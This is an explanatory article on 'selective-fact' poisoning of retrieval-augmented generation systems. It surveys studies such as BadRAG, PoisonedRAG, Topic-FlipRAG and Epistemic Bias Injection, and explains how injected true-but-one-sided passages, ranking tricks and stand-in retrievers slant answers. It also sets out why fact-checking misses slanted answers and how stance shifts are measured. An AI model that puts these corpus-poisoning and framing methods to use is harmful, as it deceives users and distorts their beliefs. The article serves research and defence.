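# Steering retrieval-augmented answers with selected facts and slanted framing

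## How retrieval-augmented answers work and what a steering attack changes

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents relevant to a question, and a language model then writes the answer from them. Bing, Perplexity, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT with web search on all work roughly like this. The method gives a model access to facts newer than its training data and makes it less likely to invent facts. It also gives whoever wrote the documents some influence over the answer.

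Attackers can use that influence by placing passages in the corpus, the collection of documents that the system can retrieve from, without changing the model. Much of the early research used false passages or planted instructions. A subtler attack uses passages that are largely true but one-sided, so that answers on a chosen topic lean in a chosen direction while other answers stay normal. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *BadRAG*, called their version "Selective-Fact as an Attack", and "selective-fact attack" is a convenient name for all attacks of this kind.

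### One question through the pipeline

Residents of the fictional town of Orrin are arguing about a harbour tram, and one of them asks a RAG system whether the town should build it. The system's corpus contains council papers, local news, encyclopedia articles and forum threads.

Before any question arrives, the system cuts these documents into passages, and an encoder turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A corpus can be very large. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) cut one copy of English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 pieces of 100 words each. The same encoder, or a companion trained alongside it, turns the resident's question into an embedding. In a chat, the system may first rewrite the question so that it makes sense without the earlier turns, as in the system that Gong, Chen and colleagues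 (2025) attacked in *Topic-FlipRAG*.

The retriever, the component that ranks documents by relevance, then compares the question's embedding with those of the passages. Two scores are common. The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Cosine similarity divides that sum by the lengths of both lists:

cosine(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q and d are the embeddings of the question and the passage, and ‖q‖ is the square root of the sum of q's squared entries. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two. If the question's embedding is (1, 2), passage A's is (2, 4) and passage B's is (6, 3), the dot product is 10 for A and 12 for B, so B ranks first. The cosine is 1.0 for A and 0.8 for B, so A ranks first. B ranks first by dot product because of the magnitude of its embedding, so an attacker who can tune a text's embedding can also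 raise its dot-product ranking by increasing that magnitude.

The retriever passes on the k highest-scoring passages, often five, and drops the rest. When k is five, the sixth-ranked passage contributes nothing to the answer, however good it is. Wu and Saxena (2025) note in *Epistemic Bias Injection* that many retrieved pages exceed 10,000 tokens (word fragments), and that a larger k would slow the system and add irrelevant material. The generator, the language model that writes the answer, then receives the question, the selected passages and a standing instruction to use them.

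No step in this sequence checks which side the passages take. Yang, Dong and colleagues point out in *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) that even retrievers that rank their candidates twice select only for relevance, so five passages can all be highly relevant to the tram and all argue against it.

### Who can write to the corpus, and what they know

Strangers write much of a typical corpus. Anyone can edit a wiki, post on a forum or put up a website that a crawler will later collect. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier estimate, which they call conservative, that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. Text can also reach a corpus indirectly. Xue and colleagues describe people collecting posts from Wikipedia or Reddit into a dataset that others download as a ready-made corpus. The operator of the final system may never have looked at the original page. Yang and colleagues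 also list user uploads and automated data pipelines as routes. A company's own staff can add text to its private corpus.

Researchers differ on how much access they give the attacker. In Wu and Saxena's study, the attacker can only publish new passages. In Topic-FlipRAG, the attacker edits existing documents, which Wu and Saxena say requires privileged access. That seems right for a newspaper's archive but too strong for a public wiki, where editing an old page takes no more privilege than adding a new one.

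The attacker's knowledge of the retriever also matters. A white-box attacker can read the retriever's parameters and so compute how well any draft passage would rank. Such access is plausible because many operators use public retrievers. Zou and colleagues note that NVIDIA's ChatRTX came with a freely downloadable one by default. BadRAG assumes white-box access to the retriever and no information about the generator.

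Black-box attackers have no access to the parameters, but two "black-box" success rates may describe attackers with very different resources. In PoisonedRAG's black-box setting, the attacker cannot even query the retriever. In *FlippedRAG* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the attacker may query the whole system without limit. Chen and colleagues had found in March 2025 that ChatGPT with web search would, on request, reproduce its retrieved text word for word. Such replies show which passages a hidden retriever selects, and an attacker can train a stand-in retriever on them. *DiscourseFlip* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also develops its passages against stand-in models. In all of these studies, the attacker cannot alter the generator, its standing instruction or the user's question.

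### Four aims

An attacker might want the system to refuse to answer questions about Orrin's tram. Xue and colleagues caused refusals of this kind by injecting ten passages, 0.04% of their corpus, that made the retrieved material look private and so set off the generator's safety training. The system retrieved these passages only for questions containing a trigger, a word or phrase the attacker had chosen. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, the attack raised GPT-4's refusal rate on triggered questions from 0.01% to 74.6%. Claude 3 Opus refused 99.5% of them, which Xue and colleagues attribute to its heavier safety training.

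The attacker might instead want the system to state a falsehood, such as that the council cancelled the tram last March when it did not. PoisonedRAG is the standard example. For each of 100 factual questions per dataset, Zou and colleagues picked a wrong answer, had GPT-4 write five short texts supporting it, and added these to a corpus of millions of texts. With Google's PaLM 2 as generator and a white-box attacker, the system gave the chosen wrong answer to 90% to 97% of the questions, depending on the dataset. The black-box attack succeeded on 91% to 99% of questions with PaLM 2, and on at least 88% with every other generator tested (versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA-2 and Vicuna).

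Both results come from work first circulated in 2024, on models that are now several generations old. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reran the attacks in spring 2025 with GPT-4o-mini as the default generator. Black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62% of target questions from Natural Questions, down from 97%. Across ten generators, the figure ranged from 54% for GPT-4o to 76% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some of the drop came from the attacker's choice of model, since success rose to 84% when GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o-mini wrote the false texts. BadRAG's refusal attack reached 81% when the retriever ranked by dot product, as Xue and colleagues had done, but only 35% when it ranked by cosine similarity.

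Zhang and colleagues also found that adding correct text displaces false text. Five extra correct passages per question cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 62% to 11%, and thirty cut it to 3%. The test favoured the defender, because each added passage ranked very high by opening with the target question itself. More importantly, this defence only works for questions that have a correct answer, and the question of whether Orrin should build a tram doesn't have one.

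A third attacker might try to spoil every answer with planted material, even answers about bread recipes or tax deadlines, but an attack that broad is easy to notice. In 2023, Zexuan Zhong and colleagues showed how to make strings of random characters that a retriever ranks highly for almost any question. When Zou and colleagues tried such strings, the strings filled 97% to 100% of the retrieved places but produced the attacker's answer only 1% to 3% of the time. Gibberish in all five places may well ruin the normal answer, but that success rate does not measure this effect.

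Slanting is narrower because the system still answers the tram question, and each statement in the answer may be true, but the answer dwells on the budget and the closed streets. Answers to questions about buses or bread don't change. This is realistic. In Zou and colleagues' tests on 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, injected texts were retrieved for fewer than 1% of the questions and changed at most 0.4% of the answers. Xue and colleagues' sentiment attack is designed to slant answers to questions that contain chosen words, while Topic-FlipRAG is designed to shift the average stance across a set of questions on one topic. Zhang and colleagues left FlippedRAG and Topic-FlipRAG out of their benchmark because those attacks' results depend heavily on the topic, so their figures for refusals and falsehoods are weak evidence of how well slanting works.

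### Sentiment, stance and emphasis

An answer can lean in its sentiment, stance or emphasis. Sentiment is how favourable or hostile the answer is towards a target. Stance is whether it supports, opposes or stays neutral on a stated question. Emphasis is which facts and aspects of the subject get space and prominence.

Suppose that the clean system, which has no injected passages, tells the resident in an even tone that the tram would save twelve minutes on the trip to the harbour, cost 90 million and close the main street for two years, and takes no side. If the answer also praises the handsome design and the able engineers but still takes no side, its sentiment has changed but its stance has not. If it keeps the flat tone and the same three facts in the same proportions but adds that on balance Orrin should not build the tram, only its stance has changed. If it spends four sentences on the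 closed street and half a sentence on the shorter trip, with no loaded words and no verdict, only its emphasis has changed, although a resident could easily come away thinking worse of the tram.

The literature treats the three differently. Chen and colleagues classify BadRAG as reaching only the level of sentiment and their own attack as reaching "perspectives". Wu and Saxena call attacks positive or negative according to the side taken, not the emotional tone. They regard framing and choice of evidence as secondary, and think an attacker is unlikely to shift beliefs through these alone without changing the stance. This is a conjecture, since their experiments measure the stance of texts and not the beliefs of readers, and one of their own examples fits it poorly. The question in that example is whether the HPV vaccine is safe for adolescents. The clean answer cites an established safety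 record from extensive trials. The skewed answer still calls the vaccine generally safe, but then turns to reports of persistent fatigue and possible long-term effects. A strict coder could mark both as "yes, safe", since much of the difference is in emphasis.

Yang and colleagues count refusals separately from these categories, because scoring them as neutral would make a system that had stopped answering look balanced.

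### Two conditions for any steering attack

A steering attack works only if the retriever selects the injected passage and the passage then changes the answer. Zou and colleagues call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition, and they separate the two in a comparison of attacks on Natural Questions. For each question, each attack injected five texts, and the system retrieved five texts in total.

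| What the attacker injected | Injected share of the five retrieved texts | Questions answered as the attacker wanted |
|---|---|---|
| The question itself and nothing else | 100% | 3% |
| Random characters tuned to match any question | 99% | 1% |
| A string optimised to make a language model give the attacker's answer | 0% | 2% |
| A false passage with no added help in ranking | 48% | 69% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 96% | 97% |

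The top two rows meet the retrieval condition but fail on generation. The optimised string never reaches the generator. The table also shows why a poisoning share, the fraction of documents that the attacker injected, is meaningful only when the set of documents is specified. Five injected texts in a corpus of 2.7 million are about two in a million, but in the last row they make up nearly everything the generator receives.

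To show that a slant meets the second condition, the answer must be compared with the clean system's answer. An answer that opposes the tram is not evidence of steering if the clean system opposed it too. In *DiscourseFlip*, Gong and colleagues therefore exclude questions on which the system already took the target stance. They count a passage as successful on a question only if the retriever selects it for that question and the answer takes the target stance.

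The first condition may be easy for a slanted passage to meet. The unassisted false passages in the fourth row took about half the places on Natural Questions, but 99% of them on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several documents. Text about the right subject ranked high enough there without any tuning, and a one-sided article on Orrin's tram is also about the right subject. It is uncertain how far such an article moves an answer when other passages on the tram are retrieved with it. PoisonedRAG's success rate was very high once more than three of the five retrieved texts were false. When Zou and colleagues retrieved fifty texts, about a tenth of them false, the black-box attack still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions.

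## How true statements can mislead

A one-sided article about Orrin's tram can leave readers with a false belief even if every sentence in it is true. The writer chooses which facts to include (selection), which to leave out (omission), how to describe them (framing) and what to imply (implicature). Most slanted passages use several of these at once, but they are worth separating because a fact-checker misses each one for a different reason.

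### Selection, omission, framing and implicature

Selection is most useful to a deceiver when there is a lot of evidence on both sides. The best-known example is the tobacco industry. In 1954 its new research committee sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 American doctors, journalists and policymakers, highlighting research that favoured the industry and questioning the rest. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) calls the promotion of convenient independent research "selective sharing". It distinguishes this from "biased production", in which the industry funded studies and published only the results it liked. The selected research can be sound. The industry also supported Wilhelm Hueper, a scientist who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. His work was useful to cigarette makers because it pointed to a cause other than smoking.

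Omission means leaving out a fact whose absence changes what the rest of the text means. A used-car seller, for example, may fail to mention that the transmission is faulty. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) calls this lying by omission and classes it as passive, since the seller says nothing about the matter. An injected passage always says something. If it leaves out the transmission while making other true statements about the car, it is closer to what the paper calls paltering, "the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression".

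Framing, in the narrow sense, is the choice of terms in which to describe a given fact. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, illustrates it with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people how to respond to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Told this, 72% chose the certain programme. When the description of the same programme was that 400 people would die, only 22% chose it. (The two descriptions match only if "200 people will be saved" means exactly 200 and not at least 200, so part of the shift may come from what the sentence suggests.)

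Entman defines framing more widely, writing that it "essentially involves selection and salience", where salience means how noticeable, meaningful or memorable a piece of information is. A frame can contain a definition of a problem, its cause, a judgment of the people responsible and a recommended remedy, and what it omits may matter as much as what it includes. This wider definition is close to emphasis. It also explains why a token sentence for the other side may change little. Entman distinguishes between including scattered opposing facts and challenging the dominant frame, and thinks journalists often do only the first. An article on the tram could mention the shorter trip and still present the closed street as what Orrin has to decide about.

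Implicature is what a sentence suggests beyond what it states. In a January 1998 interview, Jim Lehrer asked President Clinton about Monica Lewinsky, and Clinton answered that "there is not a sexual relationship". The present tense made the sentence true because the relationship had ended months earlier, but many viewers concluded that there had never been one. They assumed, as people normally do, that the reply addressed the question. People reading a RAG system's answers are likely to assume the same. If a resident asks whether Orrin should build the tram and gets a paragraph about street closures, it is natural to infer that closures are the main consideration.

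Rogers and colleagues studied paltering in negotiations. People who paltered tended to justify themselves on the grounds that their statements were true, but their targets, once they learned the facts, judged them about as harshly as outright liars. Other researchers have questioned data in several papers by Francesca Gino, one of the five authors, so it matters who collected the data for this one. On *Living #49*, a Many Co-Authors page where her co-authors answer that question, three of the four say she helped collect data for only one of two pilot studies and none of the six main experiments, and the fourth didn't know.

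### A worked example of selected evidence

Suppose each study of a treatment has a 0.7 probability of coming out favourable if the treatment works and a 0.4 probability if it doesn't. A reader who starts at even odds that the treatment works sees five studies, one favourable and four unfavourable.

If the five are a random sample, the reader can update one study at a time. A favourable study multiplies the odds that the treatment works by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75. An unfavourable one multiplies them by 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. The result is

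odds that it works = 1 × 1.75 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.11

which is about 9 to 1 against the treatment.

Now suppose the reader knows that someone picked this mix from a large pool of studies, and would have picked the same mix whether or not the treatment works. A large pool will almost certainly contain one favourable and four unfavourable studies in either case, so the mix is not evidence about whether the treatment works, and the odds stay even.

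How large the pool must be can be worked out by asking how often it would contain the studies the chooser needs.

| Where the five studies came from | Chance of this mix if the treatment works | Chance of this mix if it does not | Odds against the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of five | 2.8% | 25.9% | 9.1 to 1 |
| Chosen from ten | 35% | 94% | 2.7 to 1 |
| Chosen from twenty | 89% | over 99.9% | 1.1 to 1 |
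| Chosen from forty | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 1.0 to 1 |

A reader learns nothing from seeing four unfavourable studies from a pool of forty, but does learn something if the pool has only ten, because a working treatment would often have produced fewer than four unfavourable studies in a pool that small.

No study in this example is false, and the reader's arithmetic is right in every row. If the studies were selected, the only mistake made by a reader who arrives at 9 to 1 is assuming that they were a random sample. The resulting error can be very large. In a pool of twenty studies, for example, fourteen would be expected to be favourable if the treatment works. Someone who read all twenty and found fourteen favourable would put the odds at about 39 to 1 in favour.

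A reader who knows about the selection avoids the wrong conclusion but doesn't reach the right one, since they are left at the even odds they started with. A suspicious reader can also discount good evidence when the sample was in fact random. Someone who sees just a 10% chance that the mix was chosen from a large pool should end at about 2.7 to 1 against instead of 9 to 1.

A generator with five retrieved passages is in much the same position as this reader, and the passages don't show how they were selected. Even without an attacker, they aren't a random sample, because the retriever selects them for relevance. An attacker adds a second filter, which selects them for the side they support.

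### Propagandists who share only real studies

Weatherall and colleagues simulated what happens when this kind of selection continues over many rounds. In medical terms, scientists in their model choose between an old treatment that succeeds half the time and a new one that is slightly better but, as far as they know, could be slightly worse. In each round, the scientists who currently favour the new treatment try it on some patients. They share the results with their neighbours in a network, and everyone updates by Bayes' rule. Policymakers, who run no studies, start out sceptical of the new treatment. They hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who sees every result but passes on only the ones in which the new treatment did badly.

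Under many settings in this simulation, the scientists became more than 99% confident in the better treatment while the policymakers became nearly certain that it was worse, even though nobody fabricated data or did poor research.

The propagandist uses misleading results that honest research produces by chance. Suppose the new treatment succeeds 55% of the time. By the formula in the paper's appendix, about 26% of studies with ten patients will record fewer than five successes and wrongly suggest that it is the worse treatment. The share of misleading studies falls to about 13% with 100 patients per study and below 0.1% with 1,000. Propaganda therefore worked best when the difference between the treatments was small, the studies were small and each policymaker listened to few scientists.

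Adding scientists often made things worse. If policymakers kept listening to the same number of scientists, they gained nothing from the extra research, while the propagandist had more unlucky results to choose from. This finding is worrying for RAG because the generator receives only about five passages from a very large corpus. A bigger corpus contains more true material for every side, but the generator still receives the same number of passages.

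Weatherall and colleagues also let the propagandist run its own studies and hide unfavourable results. The best strategy was to make each study as small as possible. With enough money for 1,000 patients, the propagandist could run 1,000 studies of one patient each. If the treatment succeeds 55% of the time, about 450 of those studies would show failures, and the propagandist could publish only those. One study of all 1,000 patients would almost certainly have favoured the new treatment, leaving the propagandist nothing to publish. In many settings, though, sharing other people's results was more effective than producing new ones. Sharing existing research also costs less, and nobody can dismiss that research as industry-funded.

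The policymakers in this model are easier to fool than a careful person would be. They take each result at face value, and they count a study twice if it reaches them from both a scientist and the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist became weaker, particularly against policymakers who listened to many scientists, but the overall pattern held. The reported averages also leave out the runs in which the scientists failed to reach the right answer, which made up at most 10% of the total. The model is good evidence that selective sharing can work on people who update their beliefs sensibly but assume the results they see are representative, though it can't show how often real readers are in that position.

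A natural remedy is for readers to account for how the facts were selected when they update their beliefs, as the reader who stays at even odds does. Weatherall and colleagues suggest this but leave the details to later work. They warn that some seemingly sensible rules for discounting unreliable sources can permanently polarise a community.

Another remedy is to show both sides equally. They tested this by replacing the propagandist with a journalist who reports one result for each treatment in each round and is the policymakers' only source. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, but usually more slowly than when the journalist reported two results at random or reported everything, and equal coverage never did better than either. Reporting equal numbers is also a form of selection, and it misleads whenever the evidence is unequal. The outcome is even worse in the worked example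 above, where each pair of one favourable and one unfavourable study multiplies the odds by 1.75 × 0.5, or 0.875, however many favourable studies the pool contains. A trusting reader who saw enough such pairs would slowly become convinced that a working treatment fails.

### What checking each claim misses

Passages can mislead even when all their claims are true, so fact-checking alone is not a sufficient defence. In the worked example, a perfect fact-checker would approve all five studies whether they were a random sample or a deliberate choice, because the five studies are identical in both cases. The two cases differ in the pool the studies came from, which a reader can't learn from the five studies alone. Yang and colleagues likewise note that checking individual claims in retrieved passages doesn't establish whether the set as a whole represents the competing positions.

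Checking whether each statement in an answer is true does not reveal omissions, because a missing fact leaves no sentence to look up. To find one, a checker needs other documents on the subject and a way to decide which missing facts matter, which makes automated detection difficult. Slanted framing also passes the check, because the same outcome can be accurately described in different ways. If 200 of 600 people will survive, it is true both that "200 people will be saved" and that "400 people will die".

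A text that misleads by implicature implies a false claim without stating it. Rogers and colleagues describe a recruiter who has found only one suitable candidate, Claire, and wants a stronger bargaining position. The recruiter tells her that more than 100 people applied and that the ten with the strongest credentials got interviews. A fact-checker with access to the files would confirm both statements, but Claire will probably conclude that someone else could easily take the job, which is false. A checker could also try to identify and test what each passage implies, but it would have to guess how readers will interpret the words.

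Wu and Saxena tested claim-by-claim checking on their attack, Epistemic Bias Injection (EBI), in which a language model writes passages that strongly favour one side of a question. They used WikiCheck, an automated tool that compares each sentence with Wikipedia and labels it as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. Among the sentences that received a verdict, WikiCheck labelled 73% as supported in passages favouring one side and 79% in passages favouring the other, compared with 63% in benign passages. A filter that removed low-scoring passages would therefore have tended to remove the benign ones.

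WikiCheck confirmed roughly 23% to 25% of the sentences in the injected passages and 18% of those in the benign ones, but this doesn't show that the injected passages were more accurate. The tool gave no verdict on 68% to 69% of the injected sentences and 71% of the benign ones. Some of these sentences made no factual claim, and others made sense only in context. Doubtful material in a slanted passage could fall among the sentences without a verdict and so not affect the passage's score.

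The verdicts are also questionable. WikiCheck refuted 37% of the checkable sentences in benign passages. The benign passages in the study's main dataset are real Wikipedia pages, so if Wu and Saxena ran this test on that dataset, the tool used Wikipedia to refute more than a third of the checkable sentences taken from Wikipedia. They acknowledge that the tool is imperfect and that a sentence can look false out of context. They also suggest that model-written passages tend to use facts that a checker can easily corroborate. That seems plausible, and it would mean that the gaps of 10 and 16 points partly reflect how conventional the sentences are. The test does show that this fact-checker can't separate the attack from ordinary text.

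### How true the injected passages were

All three attack studies describe their passages as factual, but the evidence for this varies a great deal. If some passages contained falsehoods, the experiments measured the combined effect of slanting and ordinary misinformation.

Xue and colleagues write that BadRAG's selective-fact attack injects "real, biased articles" into the corpus. But by their own description, the attacker collects critical articles from outlets such as CNN or Fox, filters them and uses them to craft short passages, which the system then retrieves. Condensing an article can easily drop a qualification or turn a quoted opinion into a fact, and Xue and colleagues report no check for this. They argue that the attack works because its content is true, since GPT-4 rarely turned negative when they used negative passages that were not based on real articles. However, they also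 say that GPT-4 could recognise those passages as offensive, so the two sets differed in tone as well as in truth.

The EBI passages have a weaker connection to any source. A fairly small open model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, wrote them without source documents. Wu and Saxena say that explicit instructions for factual correctness keep the passages accurate, but the instructions in their appendix don't mention accuracy. Those instructions are to write persuasive articles that match the stance and strength of an example. An automatic filter then removed passages whose stance had drifted from the example, but no filter removed untrue ones. Wu and Saxena call the passages "factually correct" in the abstract, but in the caption to their table of examples they call them "factually plausible" and refer to the absence of detectable falsehoods. The caption's wording is much closer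 to what the WikiCheck test can support.

The examples in that table are skewed answers rather than injected passages, but they show roughly what Wu and Saxena count as true and one-sided. The reports of fatigue in the HPV vaccine answer may well exist, but a report that someone felt tired after a vaccination doesn't show that the vaccine caused it, and the answer encourages readers to think it did. The table lists the risk from this answer as vaccine hesitancy fuelled by misinformation, an odd label for an answer that contains no false statements.

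The cryptocurrency example answers a question about safety by citing the high returns of early investors in major coins. The claim may be true, but it covers only people who bought early into coins that later became major, and high returns don't show that an investment is safe. The carbon regulation example gives a contested forecast of severe economic damage and widespread manufacturing job losses, which a checker could neither confirm nor refute as fact. The clean answer to that question is also questionable, because it cites scientific consensus in support of stricter regulation, although science alone can't settle how a society should weigh the costs.

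Wu and Saxena recognise that where the evidence overwhelmingly favours one side, an attacker will find it increasingly difficult to move far from the mainstream view and remain accurate. They give well-established medical treatments as an example, but list vaccine safety among the genuinely contested topics. Their own clean answer treats the HPV vaccine's safety as well established. By their reasoning, a passage that moves readers a long way on that question probably isn't accurate.

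The study by Yang and colleagues has by far the best check of its injected documents. These are also model-written, but the model worked from passages on ProCon, a website that sets out arguments for and against public controversies. There were 588 documents, seven for each side of 42 topics. Two people independently examined three from each group of seven, 252 in all. They checked whether the supplied ProCon passages supported every verifiable claim, whether the document was clearly one-sided and whether it took the intended side. After the documents that had raised doubts were reviewed and disagreements were settled, all 252 passed all three tests.

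This is strong evidence for the property it tested. If even six of the 588 documents had been faulty, a sample drawn this way would have had less than a 4% chance of missing them all. However, the figures describe the outcome after adjudication, and Yang and colleagues don't report how many documents the annotators flagged at first. More importantly, the annotators compared each document with the passages it came from, not with independent evidence. ProCon publishes arguments by people who want to win a debate. If one of those arguments overstated a statistic, a document that repeated it faithfully would have passed.

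Yang and colleagues' experiment is the best available test of slanting with source-supported claims. The BadRAG and EBI results show what persuasive, one-sided text can do, whether or not it is true. This difference may matter little to an operator protecting a system, but it means that the claim that an attacker needs no falsehoods rests mainly on one study.

Even there, a document can claim much more than its source supports. Yang and colleagues quote an injected document in favour of electronic voting machines that keep a paper record. It says that "expert consensus" condemns the alternative, meaning online voting, and vindicates the machines. The study doesn't say whether this document was among the 252. A source could easily support the statement that many experts oppose online voting. Showing that a consensus endorses the machines takes much more, and opposition to online voting isn't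 enough, because a town can also count paper ballots by hand.

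## Measuring which way an answer leans

A slanted answer can be entirely true, so counting its errors doesn't measure the slant. Researchers instead assign each answer a position, usually by using a language model to judge it, and compare the positions of answers generated with and without the injected passages. Different measures of this shift can give very different results for the same answers, mostly because they handle refusals and random variation differently and use different baselines.

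### Negative answers and the stance score

For sentiment steering, the simplest measure is the share of answers that are hostile to the target:

share of negative answers = negative answers / all answers

Xue and colleagues report how often GPT-4's answers about a target turned negative. This measure is easy to understand but coarse. It doesn't change if an attack turns warm praise into flat description, or mild criticism into savage criticism. It also records tone, which can differ from stance. "Orrin's buses are late, filthy and dangerous, so the town should build the tram" is full of hostile words but supports the tram. Yang and colleagues found that the small model they trained to label retrieved passages sometimes confused the two. It labelled two documents that favour voting machines, including the "expert consensus" document, as opposing them because both harshly criticised online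 voting.

Their stance score sets tone aside and averages the side that each answer takes:

s = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

Each v is +1 if the answer supports the stated position, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if it opposes the position, and n is the number of answers. The score runs from −1 to +1. If three of ten answers about the tram support the position, four are neutral and three oppose it, the score is (3 − 3)/10 = 0.

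Answers can lean strongly and still score 0 overall. Five strong endorsements and five strong rejections score 0, just as ten neutral answers do. Leans on different topics can also cancel out. For example, a system that always favours trams and always opposes bridges scores 0 over equal numbers of questions about each. Because the score has only three codes, it also stays the same when an answer changes from a cautious yes to an unconditional one.

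### Refusals

Suppose an attack leaves five supporting answers, three neutral ones, one opposing one and one refusal. The score is (5 − 1)/9 = 0.44 if the refusal is excluded and (5 − 1)/10 = 0.40 if it counts as neutral. Yang and colleagues exclude refusals, answers that a content filter blocked and answers that the judge failed to label properly. They report the number of exclusions separately.

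Excluding unusable answers can also mislead. An attack might change no stance but make the system refuse the three questions on which it used to oppose the tram. Three supporting and four neutral answers remain, so the score rises from 0 to 3/7, or 0.43, which looks like successful steering. Pairing the results by question avoids this error, provided a question is kept only if it got a usable answer both before and after the attack. The seven remaining questions score 0.43 both times, so the change is zero. Yang and colleagues pair questions this way when they compare a defended system with an undefended one.

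In the original example, the paired result depends on how the system answered the refused question before the attack.

| Treatment of the refused question | Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude it only after the attack | 0 | 0.44 | +0.44 |
| Count the refusal as neutral | 0 | 0.40 | +0.40 |
| Count the refusal as opposing | 0 | 0.30 | +0.30 |
| Count the refusal as supporting | 0 | 0.50 | +0.50 |
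| Exclude it both times (earlier answer opposed) | 0.11 | 0.44 | +0.33 |
| Exclude it both times (earlier answer neutral) | 0 | 0.44 | +0.44 |
| Exclude it both times (earlier answer supported) | −0.11 | 0.44 | +0.56 |

One refusal matters much less among the 210 questions that Yang and colleagues used, but some models produce many refusals. In one of their tests, 18 of the 210 answers from Google's Gemma-4-31B were unusable, and the other 192 scored +0.32. Coding all 18 as opposing would lower the score to +0.20, and coding them as supporting would raise it to +0.38. Yang and colleagues ran a similar check on their main defence results by assigning each refusal to each of the three codes, and no result changed direction. A deployed system might refuse more often, because the generators in these experiments had a standing instruction not to refuse or complain of insufficient documents.

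### Average stance variation

In Topic-FlipRAG, Gong and colleagues code answers as 0 (opposing), 1 (neutral) or 2 (supporting). Their average stance variation (ASV) is the average absolute difference between an answer's score before the attack, a, and its score afterwards, b:

ASV = (|b₁ − a₁| + |b₂ − a₂| + … + |bₙ − aₙ|) / n

ASV runs from 0 to 2 and counts all changes in stance, including those away from the attacker's goal and those the attack didn't cause. Suppose the clean system answers the ten tram questions twice, and in the second run one answer changes from supporting to neutral and another from neutral to supporting. The stance score is 0 both times, but the ASV between the two runs is 0.2.

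The generators in this study ran at a temperature of 1.0, a setting that leaves a good deal of randomness in the choice of words. Clean runs differed from each other by about 0.24, as if one answer in four had moved by one step. Gong and colleagues therefore also report a corrected figure:

ΔASV = ASV − ASV between clean runs

With Qwen2.5 as the generator, Topic-FlipRAG's raw ASV was 0.49. The corrected figure is 0.26 in the paper's text and 0.25 in its results table, which matches 0.49 − 0.24. About half of the raw figure would therefore have appeared without any attack. The correction matters even more for weak attacks. An older method called PAT had a raw ASV of 0.28, more than half of Topic-FlipRAG's, but a corrected ASV of 0.04, about a sixth of Topic-FlipRAG's.

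Subtraction is only a rough fix because absolute differences don't simply add up. If the clean system supports the tram half the time and opposes it half the time, two clean runs differ by two points half the time, so their ASV is 1. If an attack then makes the system support the tram every time, the attacked answer also differs from a clean one by two points half the time. The ASV is still 1 and the ΔASV is 0, although the average score has risen from 1 to 2. Conversely, if the clean system is always neutral and an attack makes it support or oppose the tram at random, the ΔASV is 1 even though the answers lean neither way on average.

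A signed average avoids both errors, because random movements in opposite directions tend to cancel. In DiscourseFlip, Gong and colleagues keep the name ASV but redefine it as the average movement towards the attacker's target. They report it as a percentage but don't say whether 100% means one step on the scale or two, so their percentages can't be compared with Topic-FlipRAG's 0.49.

DiscourseFlip also reports the share of questions on which the answer moved towards the target. This measure ignores answers that moved the other way, so random variation inflates it. In one test, PoisonedRAG's texts reached the generator for 0.8% of questions, but 4.5% of answers moved towards the target. A passage the generator never received can't have changed its answer, so at least four-fifths of those movements had some other cause. This happened even at a temperature of zero, which should make answers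 nearly repeatable.

### The polarization score

All of these measures need someone or something to label each answer. Wu and Saxena designed the polarization score to work without labels. It starts from a small set of passages that argue different positions on one question, which they call anchors. In their attack, a language model wrote eight of these for each question. An encoder turns the anchors into embeddings, and a standard technique called principal component analysis finds the direction along which the embeddings differ most:

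u = the direction of length 1 that maximises Var(u · e)

Here e stands for the embeddings of the anchors, and Var is the variance of the resulting numbers. The score of any other text d on the same question is its position along that direction:

PS(d) = u · e(d)

Suppose four anchors about the tram have the two-dimensional embeddings (−0.6, −0.8), (−0.3, −0.4), (0.3, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.8). They lie on one line, so u is (0.6, 0.8), and their scores are −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1. A new passage with the embedding (0.5, 0) scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.3. A passage at (0.1, 0.3) has quite a different embedding but also scores 0.3, because the score depends only on the position along u.

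The calculation doesn't show which end of the line means support, since (−0.6, −0.8) fits the anchors equally well, so someone has to read a few passages to find out. A more serious problem is that the direction of greatest difference might not be stance. Wu and Saxena argue that it must be, because the anchors share a topic and vary only in stance. But they asked the model for a range of perspectives that read as if different authors had written them. If the anchors against the tram mostly discuss money and those in favour mostly discuss air quality, the line could largely separate financial writing from environmental writing, and a neutral article about the town's budget would look like opposition.

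Wu and Saxena also prove that two texts with similar embeddings must have similar scores. They present this as a useful property, but it can also hide a reversal of position. If an encoder places "Orrin should build the tram" close to "Orrin should not build the tram", the two sentences will get nearly the same score.

As a test of the score, GPT-5.2 rated 350 passages on 50 questions, using a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. The average rank correlation between the score and these ratings was 0.91. Rank correlation is 1 when two orderings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With seven passages per question, 0.91 means roughly that the two orderings differ by two or three swapped pairs of neighbours.

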